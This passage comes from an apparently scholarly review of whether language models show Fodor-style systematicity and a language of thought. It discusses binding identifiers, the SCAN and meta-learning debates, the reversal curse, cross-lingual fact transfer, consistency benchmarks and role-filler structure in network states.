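To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the identifier attached to Bob, k₂, and retrieves the attribute with the same identifier. The identifiers k₁ and k₂ don't depend on the words they are attached to. If researchers swap the identifiers on "friendly" and "tall", the model should therefore say that Bob is friendly rather than tall.

Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and Llama model they examined, and could transfer identifiers from one task to another. The mechanism is simpler than Smolensky's tensor products. The model adds a label to each item instead of multiplying fillers by roles, so its representations don't grow.

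But a grammar also has to record roles, which a shared label leaves out. In "John loves Mary", a shared identifier would show that John and Mary belong to the same fact, but not who loves whom. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* points out that Feng and Steinhardt's work did not test this, because the subjects and objects of their verbs could not change places. For a sentence such as "Ann loves pie", a model needs only to link Ann with pie.

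Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a richer arrangement in versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. Their texts stated several facts about each person or object. For instance, one text said where Sean and Jose came from and where they now lived:

| Person | Comes from | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
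| Jose | Austin | Berlin |

In the middle layers, the models' states for the four cities formed a similar grid, with one direction corresponding to the person and another to the relation. The researchers then gave the pair "Sean to Perm" as an example and asked for the matching city for Jose. By their account, the model takes the relation from Perm and the person from Jose, which together identify the cell containing Berlin.

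To test this, they shifted the recorded relation or person by one step. The original answer became less likely, and the answer in the neighbouring cell became more likely. Disturbing the states along the grid's directions also made the models much less accurate, while disturbances along random directions had little effect.

The grid is good evidence that a model can track a person and a relation separately. However, its rows and columns follow the order in which the text introduces people and relations, so a column may stand for "the second relation mentioned" more than for "lives in". "Lives in" also can't be reversed, since Jose can live in Berlin but not the other way round. With a reversible relation such as loving, the same person would need their own row and would also have to appear as an entry in someone else's.

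### How models find the right pair

Even when a model stores pairs correctly, it may retrieve them in more than one way. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three possibilities with pairs of texts that state who loves which food or drink, as in this example:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
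| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the state at the end of the question about Ann into the run with the question about Tim. If the copied state contains a position, the model should look at the second pair in the first text and answer "jam". If it contains the name Ann, the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

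All nine models used a mixture of the three mechanisms. With 20 groups of items, Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many of its other answers came from neighbouring groups. The name and the pointer partly made up for this. A formula combining all three mechanisms closely matched the model's predicted probabilities, scoring 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

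A classical machine would normally retrieve the tenth pair in the same way as the first. The models' retrieval depends on a pair's position, which suggests that they don't have one general operation for finding the filler of a role. But people also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and few would conclude from this that human thought has no structure. The models' dependence on position may reflect a limit on memory as much as a lack of roles and fillers.

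### How training produces binding

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the principles of neural networks don't guarantee systematic representations. Researchers can now train small networks and see when such representations appear.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, mixed with irrelevant lines, and end with a query for the value of z. The model had to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8.

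At first the model guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Later in training, it learned to follow the chain of variables, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%.

To examine how the final model did this, Wu, Geiger and Millière changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from 8 to 3, and copied states from the changed run into the original. This let them follow the number as attention heads moved it from line to line. The model used one of these heads in two different steps. They also found separate sets of directions for variable names and for numbers. Exchanging only one set had the expected effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% of the time for names.

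This comes close to separating roles from fillers, with the variable as the role and the number as its filler. The model's answers were almost perfectly systematic, but it kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, it often sent the number straight to the end of the program instead of following the chain.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what leads networks to learn symbolic mechanisms. In their main task, a network had to continue a pattern, such as ABA or ABB, with arbitrary words. After seeing "dog cat dog", for example, it should complete "pen cup" with "pen". They calculated the average state for an item in role A and in role B, exchanged the two, and measured how often the network switched to the answer for the other pattern.

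The exchange almost never worked in networks trained on 200 examples, but always worked in those trained on 100,000 or more. It worked 98% of the time when each word could appear in either role during training, but almost never when every word always appeared in the same role. Networks trained with that restriction still gave nearly perfect answers on test items that followed it, because they could rely on the words instead of the pattern.

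Li and Webb found a similar but weaker effect in sequences of names and attributes such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". Exchanging binding identifiers worked every time without the restriction and 44% of the time with it. A simpler network without attention also learned both tasks and responded to the exchanges, so these results are not specific to transformers.

These results partly support both sides of the older debate. As Fodor and Pylyshyn said, a network's architecture doesn't guarantee representations of roles, since the same kind of network may or may not develop them. But sufficiently varied training can produce them without anyone building them in. In ordinary text, people's names appear both before and after "loves", whereas "pie" rarely comes before it. If large models learn as Li and Webb's small ones did, they may have more general representations of roles for people than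 for pies.

### Binding across languages

Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, as the first to establish a binding in one language and retrieve it in another. They used a model that accepts both images and text. For example, an image might show a yellow cone and a blue cube, with a French text stating which item was in the yellow object and which was in the blue one. The model would then be asked in English what was in the cone. To answer, it had to find the cone's colour in the image and use that colour to find the right item in the French text.

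With English, French, Mandarin and Arabic, the model chose the right item out of two at least 90% of the time in every combination of text and question languages. The strength of its preference for that item, measured as the difference between the two items' log-probabilities, varied much more. The average difference was 5.45 when both the text and the question were in English, and 2.80 when the text was in Mandarin and the question in Arabic. If these are natural logarithms, the typical odds in favour of the right item were about 230 to 1 in the first case and about 16 to 1 in the second. Among closely related languages, such as English, Dutch and German, the difference never fell below 5.

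The researchers also swapped the model's internal states for the two objects. When the text and question were in the same language, the swap had the most effect around layer 15. When the languages differed, the effect peaked around layer 20 and was smaller.

Chakraborty and colleagues call the weaker preference a collapse, but the model still usually gave the right answer. The results are consistent with binding that survives a change of language but becomes weaker. Part of the drop may be unrelated to binding, because Arabic prompts took about 28% more tokens than English ones, and 12% of the Arabic prompts were too long for the model's context limit. The task also paired colours with items, and a colour and an item can't exchange roles as John and Mary can.

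There seems to be no equivalent study of text-only models. One could extract binding identifiers from an English passage about Alice and Bob and swap them in a French or Chinese passage. If the model then mixed up the two people's attributes, that would be evidence that it binds concepts in a way shared across languages, just as the English-derived direction is evidence of a shared way to represent negation.

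### The score so far

The six properties from *The best game in town* have very different amounts of support:

| Property | Most relevant evidence | Tested across languages? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate swaps of operation, operand and language | Yes | Good for short phrases |
| Role-filler independence | Binding identifiers, and separate directions for variables and numbers | Only with images and text | Moderate |
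| Predicate–argument structure | The grid of people and relations | No | Limited |
| Logical operators | Adding and removing "not" | Yes, in eight languages | Good for simple negation, but not for scope |
| Inferential promiscuity | Addition features that also work in citations | No | Weak |
| Abstract content | Concepts and operations from one language that work in others | Yes | Strong |

Role-filler independence scores higher than predicate–argument structure because several interventions have moved a role or identifier from one item to another. Zhang and McCoy's measurements also suggest a common vector for *actor* as subject and as object. The evidence for predicate–argument structure lacks an intervention that swaps two people in a reversible relation and leaves everything else the same. The attention heads where Denning and colleagues found role information would be a natural place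 to try this.

The low score for inferential promiscuity is partly due to the choice of experiments. In most of them, a model translates, completes a pattern or retrieves a stated fact. These tasks show that it can use a representation in a new language or sentence, but they rarely test whether it can freely use a fact learned in one context to draw conclusions about another.

The checklist describes properties that tend to occur together in one mind, but much of this evidence comes from different models. Llama 3.1 8B is a partial exception because it appears in both the negation study and the work on retrieving pairs, but the researchers examined the two abilities separately. "John doesn't love Mary, but Mary loves John" requires both abilities at once, because the model has to negate John's love for Mary without negating Mary's love for John.

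## Behavioural tests of recombination and consistency

Researchers can also test a network for systematicity from its behaviour alone, by teaching it some combinations of words and checking whether it can handle others.

It is hard to design a test that memory alone can't pass. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, illustrate this with a tiny language invented by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised all 100 sentences separately. Both understand everything in the language. To tell them apart, Evans proposed teaching them a new name in a single sentence and then combining it with the other predicates. Only the first speaker should understand the new sentences.

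### The "jump" test

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested neural networks in this way. Its dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means to turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were the standard design for language tasks before transformers.

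In the most important test, the networks learned "jump" only by itself. They learned "walk", "run" and "look" both alone and in longer commands such as "walk twice". They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". These are the best scores that any of the networks achieved:

| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer sequences of actions than any in training | 20.8% |
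| Longer commands with "turn left", learned only by itself | 90.3% |
| Longer commands with "jump", learned only by itself | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the action of jumping occurred only with the command "jump" on its own. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%. The networks therefore learned to recombine "jump" gradually from examples, not by applying a rule for "twice" to a new verb.

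Even the successes were uneven. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought human minds never have this kind of gap.

A good score on SCAN is harder to interpret than a bad one. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was designed for, and that networks that do well on it may do badly at turning actions back into commands. Many later methods are nearly perfect on SCAN and similar tests, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) points out that these methods need either extra training data or special architectures that may not work elsewhere.

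Failures can be misleading too. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish between using known words in familiar structures and building new structures. In artificial tests, standard transformers are nearly perfect with familiar structures but fail almost completely with new ones, such as sentences with more nested phrases than any in training. But some of these failures came from accidental features of the notation the networks had to answer in. When researchers removed those features without changing the meaning, the same kind of network did much better.

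### Learning how to recombine

A word like "twice" always means the same thing in SCAN, so a network can do well by learning what tends to go with it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, prevented this by training a transformer on many short episodes, each with its own invented language. A word that means "red" in one episode might mean "repeat three times" in the next. In each episode, the network sees some phrases with their translations into coloured circles and has to translate new phrases. Memorising word meanings is useless, so the network has to learn how to work out a language from a few examples, which researchers call meta-learning.

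The network was about as accurate as people on new tasks of this kind and made similar mistakes. Lake and Baroni compared seven models and found that only this one was both systematic and flexible enough to match people. They concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Russin and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary text can also be a kind of meta-learning, which would help explain why large language models recombine words better than the networks of 2017.

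Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They found that 179 of the 200 test episodes used combinations of rules that had already occurred in training, ignoring which words stood for which rules. The network could have memorised these combinations and learned to match them with new words. When they ran the network ten times on every question, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% correctly in its three worst episodes.

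In the worst episode, "fep" meant "repeat twice" and "gazzer" meant "repeat three times". Several examples showed what "gazzer" meant, but "fep" appeared in only one, together with "gazzer". In that example one circle became six, and "gazzer" accounted for a factor of three, so "fep" had to account for the remaining factor of two. But the network often treated "fep" as if it also meant "repeat three times".

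These results count against the claim that meta-learning guarantees systematic behaviour, since a system that reliably applied the rules would have no such episodes. They are weaker evidence that the network is less systematic than people, because Woydt and colleagues picked out the worst three of 200 episodes and did not test people on them. Matching new words to familiar rules is also an achievement, because the network has to assign a new filler to each role.

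In their paper's title, they claim more broadly that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. Their experiments cover only Lake and Baroni's network, which must produce its answer immediately, with no step for checking it. They call this a major weakness and recent reasoning models an important advance on it. The transformer that Wu, Geiger and Millière trained to follow chains of variables is also a counterexample to the broader claim, though on a narrow task.

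Other critics found that Lake and Baroni's network could not handle more repetitions than it had seen in training. Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends on whether the network should be compared with an ideal symbolic system that never makes mistakes or with real people. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds have to be systematic, and a network that behaves like people most of the time doesn't by itself explain this.

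### Judging grammar

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, published in *Biolinguistics*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) used 26 prompts to test o3-mini-high, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on the structure of real English. They concluded that deep learning is "hitting a wall" on compositionality.

The model rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences in one list, such as "Kim expects Saul to like herself", but accepted only two of the five grammatical ones. It therefore scored 13 out of 16, while rejecting every sentence would have scored 11. In another list, it rated only one of ten borderline sentences "partially acceptable". It also had trouble with invented words. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical if "dog" can mean "follow", meaning that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The researchers replaced "dog" with "glart"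 and added an extra "glarts" at the end, which made the sentence ungrammatical, but the model accepted it.

Some of the items are poor tests of compositional ability. Murphy and colleagues count "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul" as grammatical because Saul might be a prize, such as a pet or a robot. Many people would probably reject this sentence unless someone explained it. The model also accepted "More women have finished university than he has", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. The researchers acknowledge that the samples were small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

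The study also asks models to judge sentences, which is different from using grammar. A more direct method is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to different continuations. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows the structure should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although "cabinet" is the nearest noun. Millière and Buckner report that modern models pass many tests like this. Some models learned the rule from texts in which the subject and verb were always next to each other, then applied it to sentences that separated them. The *Biolinguistics* results therefore show that one model of early 2025 was an unreliable judge of difficult sentences, but not that it lacked grammatical structure. They are also a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

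### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't do this with facts they learned in training.

"The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-3 was fine-tuned on facts about fictitious people, with 30 wordings of each fact. Some facts had the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others had the name first. The model was then given a description and asked for the name. It was right 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training. If the name had come first, it was never right, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could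 name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

The reversal curse is closer to a failure of inferential promiscuity than to the failure of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Systematicity concerns which thoughts someone can have, not which ones they believe, and the model can understand a fact in either order. It easily reverses a fact that is in the prompt, but it can't access from one direction a fact it learned in training only in the other.

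The main cause seems to be the order of words in training. A text that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains a model to get from the name to the music, but not from the music to the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, training on one order can leave the connections for the other at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled experiments in which models trained on both orders became almost equally accurate in both directions, so the problem was not a failure to understand inverse relations.

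Other changes to training also help models with reversal tasks. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance by training models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact. A model with a different training objective scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero, according to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023).

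The gap is smaller in some newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones. The researchers concluded that models store the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it. But a model could also answer the reversed multiple-choice questions using only the direction it learned. If "Valentina Tereshkova" is one of the options, the model can start from her name and recall that she was the first woman in space.

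A model that answers in both directions may still represent the fact as two associations rather than one relation. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) studied models that learned by filling in hidden words, a method that reduces the reversal curse, and found that they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

### Facts learned in another language

If a model stored each fact once, in a code that all its languages share, it should be able to use that fact in any language it handles well. But Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026) report in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* that models can't retrieve much of what they learned from English when prompted in other languages. They tested transfer from English to Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, Polish and Czech.

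A model might know a fact in two languages only because its training data included that fact in both. To rule this out, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested a model on facts about people and things that had appeared in its training data in English but never in Persian. Its transfer score in Persian was 39.9%. Even this may exaggerate the transfer, since the researchers estimated that a model with no relevant knowledge would get about 26% of answers right. A model may also know a fact in several languages without sharing it between them. *Skill Issue* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models often seemed to store the same knowledge twice.

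Grammar also transfers imperfectly. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree* (2026) gave models evidence in one language that sentences have a hierarchical structure, then trained them on a second language without that evidence. The models carried over only a small bias towards hierarchical rules. The effect depended on the pair of languages, and shared vocabulary was crucial to it, though a purely abstract grammar would not need shared words.

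These findings may not conflict with the experiments in which models moved concepts freely between languages, because recalling a fact from training is harder than using what is in the prompt. In those experiments, the prompt contained the word for a lemon or a book, and the model only had to express it in another language. The facts that Chakraborty and colleagues' model retrieved across languages were also in its prompt. When a model has to recall a fact from training, the question has to lead it to that fact. A Persian spelling of a name may not activate what the model learned from the English spelling, even if the two languages share most of their concepts in the model.

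The reversal curse has the same pattern. Models can usually reverse or translate a fact given in the prompt, but they may recall a fact from training only in the direction or language in which they learned it. Shared concepts are therefore compatible with separate stores of knowledge. This fits the representational version of the language of thought hypothesis, which doesn't specify how a thinker stores beliefs. It fits less well with a belief box whose sentences are available to every train of thought.

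### Right once and right every time

A model's average score may not show whether it has an ability in general or only in most of the cases tested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both average scores and consistency for 18 current models. The exam has 544 simple questions, in groups of four that require the same skill. Within a group, the questions differ in details such as the names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

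From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on single tries, but passed this stricter test on an average of only 86% of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92%.

Some drop is inevitable. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 16 answers right in a row with probability

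0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The real figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions, so fewer groups contain an error. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

The pattern within groups is more relevant to systematicity. If a model lacked a skill, it should tend to fail all four questions that require it. In the 12 best models, however, failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others, and most groups with any failure had only one problem question. This resembles the networks' uneven performance on SCAN. But different models often failed the same question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so that variant was probably harder for models in a way the researchers had not intended.

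Most of the errors also have little to do with recombining thoughts. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects. On groups of text questions about arithmetic, symbols and following rules, GPT-6.2 Astra passed the strict test 98% of the time. Some of these questions involve rearranging strings or applying rules to meaningless symbols, which is fairly close to SCAN. No category tests grammar judgements, so we can't tell from the exam how current models would do on Murphy and colleagues' sentences.

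About 8% of wrong answers are more relevant, because the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked. For instance, it might give the standard answer to a well-known riddle when the question had changed a crucial detail. The model may be able to represent the changed riddle and still follow a stronger association with the original. This kind of error would be more serious in a moral judgement than in a riddle.

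The exam does not show that people are more consistent than models. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some models had failed and removed those that people found difficult. On the remaining questions that the researchers tested, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try. If their errors were independent, they would be right 16 times in a row only about 21% of the time. Their errors may well cluster too, but nobody tested the same people repeatedly.

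### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence (what someone knows or is able to do) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Behavioural tests measure performance, so researchers have to infer competence from it.

Psychologists have long had trouble inferring what a subject understands from how it performs on a test. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* describes a task in which an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Researchers took success as evidence that animals understand the relation "same", but later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how much variety there was in a set of items. Failure can also be misread, since a child who fails a test may be distracted or uninterested.

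Behaviour can still settle some questions. If a network fails on "jump twice", it can't reliably apply "twice" to new verbs, whatever its internal states are like. Success on thousands of new commands rules out reliance on a list of the commands seen in training, but the network could still be using any of many other mechanisms, including a large set of overlapping shortcuts. If researchers found no systematic representations inside a network with fully systematic behaviour, they would refute the central inference of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

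Two experiments described in the same survey show how poorly a model's performance can match its internal structure. In one, a transformer learned to predict the next turn in Manhattan taxi journeys very well, but the map implied by its predictions contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to make detours, it produced far fewer valid routes. In the other, a transformer failed on new combinations of familiar elements even though the researchers could read those elements from its activations. It succeeded only after they added a second network that received the elements directly.

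## Whether the findings support, refute or sidestep the hypothesis

Someone could take the experiments on language models as evidence that the models have a language of thought, as evidence that thinking doesn't need one, or as irrelevant to a hypothesis about human minds. Each reading fits one version of the hypothesis better than the others.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic used the words "sometimes" and "a kind of" to hedge its claim that Claude has a universal language of thought. It described a shared space "where meanings exist and where thinking can happen before being translated" into a particular language. The claim is mostly that different languages share this space. Anthropic did not mention Fodor or say that the space has a grammar.

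The claim that models share representations across languages has held up well. Researchers have found shared representations in models from several developers, and have moved concepts from one translation prompt into another. The claim that these representations are universal is harder to defend. Anthropic's example used only English, French and Chinese, and features that respond to both English and Russian text are less reliable in Serbian. Anthropic also inferred that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another, but other models did this only some of the time in tests of factual recall.

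The evidence about thinking is weaker. Getting from "small" to "large" takes a single step. The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas is a better example, because Claude uses an intermediate concept to answer it. Anthropic described Claude as activating features for "Dallas is in Texas" and then connecting them to a separate fact about the capital of Texas. But the intermediate state need not resemble a sentence about Dallas, since the concept of Texas and a request for a capital would be enough to produce "Austin".

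### Shared features as support

Researchers found concepts in Claude that work in several languages, and they could replace an operation such as *opposite* with another without changing the concept it applied to. These findings resemble a code that is separate from any spoken language and built from reusable parts, although nobody designed Claude to have one. The experiments didn't show that the concepts have a grammar.

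McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, supply much of what was missing. They tested whether the states of ordinary networks are close to the role–filler structures that Smolensky, one of the team, had proposed decades earlier. With f for a filler's vector and r for a role's, they calculated the state for a whole input as

state ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

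Here W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's coordinates. The researchers adjusted all these numbers to bring the formula as close as possible to the network's real states, then replaced the real states with the calculated ones. They did this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. On average, the model's accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task.

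Because the formula is a sum, it also predicts how to edit a state:

new state = old state − (*polite* as object adjective) + (*polite* as subject adjective)

When the researchers made this edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate for 31 kinds of edit was 90%. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic expression also worked about 98% of the time. When order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, this is similar to exchanging John and Mary in "John loves Mary".

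The formula might conceal a separate entry for each pair, such as *polite as subject adjective*. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out when they fitted it. With small networks that processed lists of letters, for example, they left out every list with C in third place, then used the vectors for *C* and *third* to predict the missing combination. If a network stored each pair as an unrelated item, the best one could do would be to guess which leftover letter went in which empty place. With three missing pairs, there are six ways to match them, so a guess would be right one time in six. When several pairs were missing, the formula did better than guessing for nearly every network, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

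The edited sentences were in English, so these results don't show that languages share the roles. *The Same but Different*, a case study of English and Chinese, addresses that question more directly. It found evidence that models use the same circuit when both languages use the same grammatical process. But such a circuit might handle only grammar, as the shared feature for grammatical gender does, and not help represent what a sentence is about.

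The most serious objection to this reading comes from work on human minds. Attah and Machery (2023) argue in *Is evidence of language-like properties evidence of a language-of-thought architecture?* that the evidence in *The best game in town* is also consistent with the other representational formats that the survey accepts.

The multilingual features that prompted the comparison with Fodor are weaker evidence for a language of thought than the edits to roles, which had nothing to do with translation. Some invented percentages show why. Suppose a shared feature for smallness had a 90% chance of appearing in a model with a language of thought, and an 80% chance in a model whose concepts were only points in a space where similar meanings are close together. Finding the feature would multiply the odds in favour of a language of thought by 90/80, or about 1.1. If edits to roles had a 90% chance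 of working in the first model and a 10% chance in the second, their success would multiply the odds by nine.

The objection also depends on how one understands the six properties in the survey. A network could have all six and still lack a language of thought if they are symptoms of a deeper mechanism, but not if a language of thought consists only of having them. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which language models learned logical concepts and used them to form and revise hypotheses. It concludes that certain models meet the criterion if logical concepts are part of what a language of thought is. Defining a language of thought by its properties makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but less ambitious, because it no longer competes with neural networks as an explanation if a network can have those properties too.

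### Shared features as evidence against it

Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned from behaviour to mechanism, so their argument is much weaker if a different kind of system can behave in the same way. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks, judged by the same standards as people, are comparable to them in compositionality, productivity and the assumptions that let people learn rules from a few examples. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data had.

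Griffiths and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The first describes the problem a system solves, the second describes the procedure and representations it uses, and the third describes its physical machinery. Logic may correctly describe the problem of drawing valid conclusions even if the mind's procedure is nothing like applying logical rules. On this view, systematic behaviour shows that people solve problems that have a symbolic structure, but not whether they use symbols to solve them.

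A network can perform a rule-governed task such as addition by other means. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. If the estimate narrows the answer to the nineties, the answer must be 95, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1.

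Millière and Buckner discuss a similar case, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that researchers could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Changing a square's state in the activations also changed the network's next move to fit the altered board. However, further research suggested that the network tracked the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflicted, rather than a single procedure.

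Human thought may not be fully classical either. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* found that language models fit the way people learned logical rules more closely than symbolic models with built-in logical concepts did. The paper suggests that language models may do more than implement existing theories of logical thought.

A more direct attempt at refutation is much weaker. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, trained pairs of small networks to meet at a treasure on a 5 × 5 grid. Pairs that developed their own signals took 28.7 steps on average, while pairs with a fixed code of four symbols took 43.2. Zhang takes this as evidence that the networks' thinking is not language-like. But the networks used the code to send messages, and a thinker's inner code can differ from the one it communicates in. The task also barely required communication, since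 each network could see its own position and the treasure. No square is more than eight steps from the treasure, so both networks could have gone there and waited. Neither group had learned the task well, and the gap between them may only reflect how training went.

The main difficulty for this reading is that a network might behave systematically because it has symbols of some kind. McCoy and colleagues argue that neural networks have an implicit symbolic structure, so their success doesn't show that theories of thought can do without symbols. Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument were refuted, their conclusion could still be true of people. Piccinini (2025) also points out, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, that the hypothesis can cover all of cognition or only a few processes. A model that adds by heuristics is a counterexample to the claim that all thinking uses a classical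 code, but not to the claim that some of it does.

### Shared features as beside the point

Fodor's hypothesis was meant to explain human thought, and language models learn very differently from people. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, whereas models train on trillions. With at least ten thousand times as much data, a model could reach similar abilities in a way that a child could not.

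The hypothesis is about beliefs and desires as well as representations. Goldstein and Levinstein apply two conditions from Fodor's work to language models. The internal states must cause behaviour, and reasoning with them must follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology. They argue that models meet both, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. So a model might have inner sentences without anything corresponding to Fodor's belief box.

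Even the structure of those sentences may come from the training text. Griffiths and colleagues observe that modern networks behave in these human-like ways only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as natural language, mathematics and computer code. Networks trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video recorded from a person's point of view, don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. A model has to keep track of subjects and objects to predict English sentences, because English grammar distinguishes them. Its roles and fillers could be a copy of that grammar, and its multilingual concepts could arise because people write about the same things in every language.

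This is less damaging if the structure of the text comes from the thoughts of the people who wrote it. Models would then be indirect evidence about human thought. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether models represent distinctions that thought requires but the words don't mark. For example, "Every man didn't win" can mean that no man won or that not every man did. A model that had recovered the writer's thought should represent these meanings differently, depending on the context, but one that had only copied the form of sentences would have no reason to.

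If models do inherit their structure, they fit some versions of the hypothesis better than others. Piccinini explains that comparing Mentalese to computer code more or less committed Fodor to saying that Mentalese is innate, because people could hardly learn to think in such a code if their surroundings contained nothing like it. This reason for innateness doesn't apply to language models, since their training data contain plenty of computer code and logic.

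Models may be closer to a different tradition, associated with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which people learn a natural language, internalise it and then use it to think. Piccinini counts this as a version of the language of thought hypothesis. The fit is imperfect, because someone who internalises French should presumably think in French, whereas the middle layers of multilingual models seem largely neutral between languages.

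The findings still seem relevant, because Fodor and Pylyshyn made a general argument about what networks can explain. A network that learns roles and fillers bears on that argument wherever its training data came from. Ordinary text doesn't label agents and patients, so the network also has to work out the structure itself. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks did this only when their training was varied enough. McCoy and colleagues found role–filler structure even in small networks trained only to manipulate lists of letters, though such tasks are themselves symbolic. They conclude that symbolic structure can emerge through learning in systems that don't start with symbols. This weakens the case that such structure must be innate, but how far it applies to children depends on how much the difference between their data and the networks' matters.

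### Whether a successful network has only built a classical system

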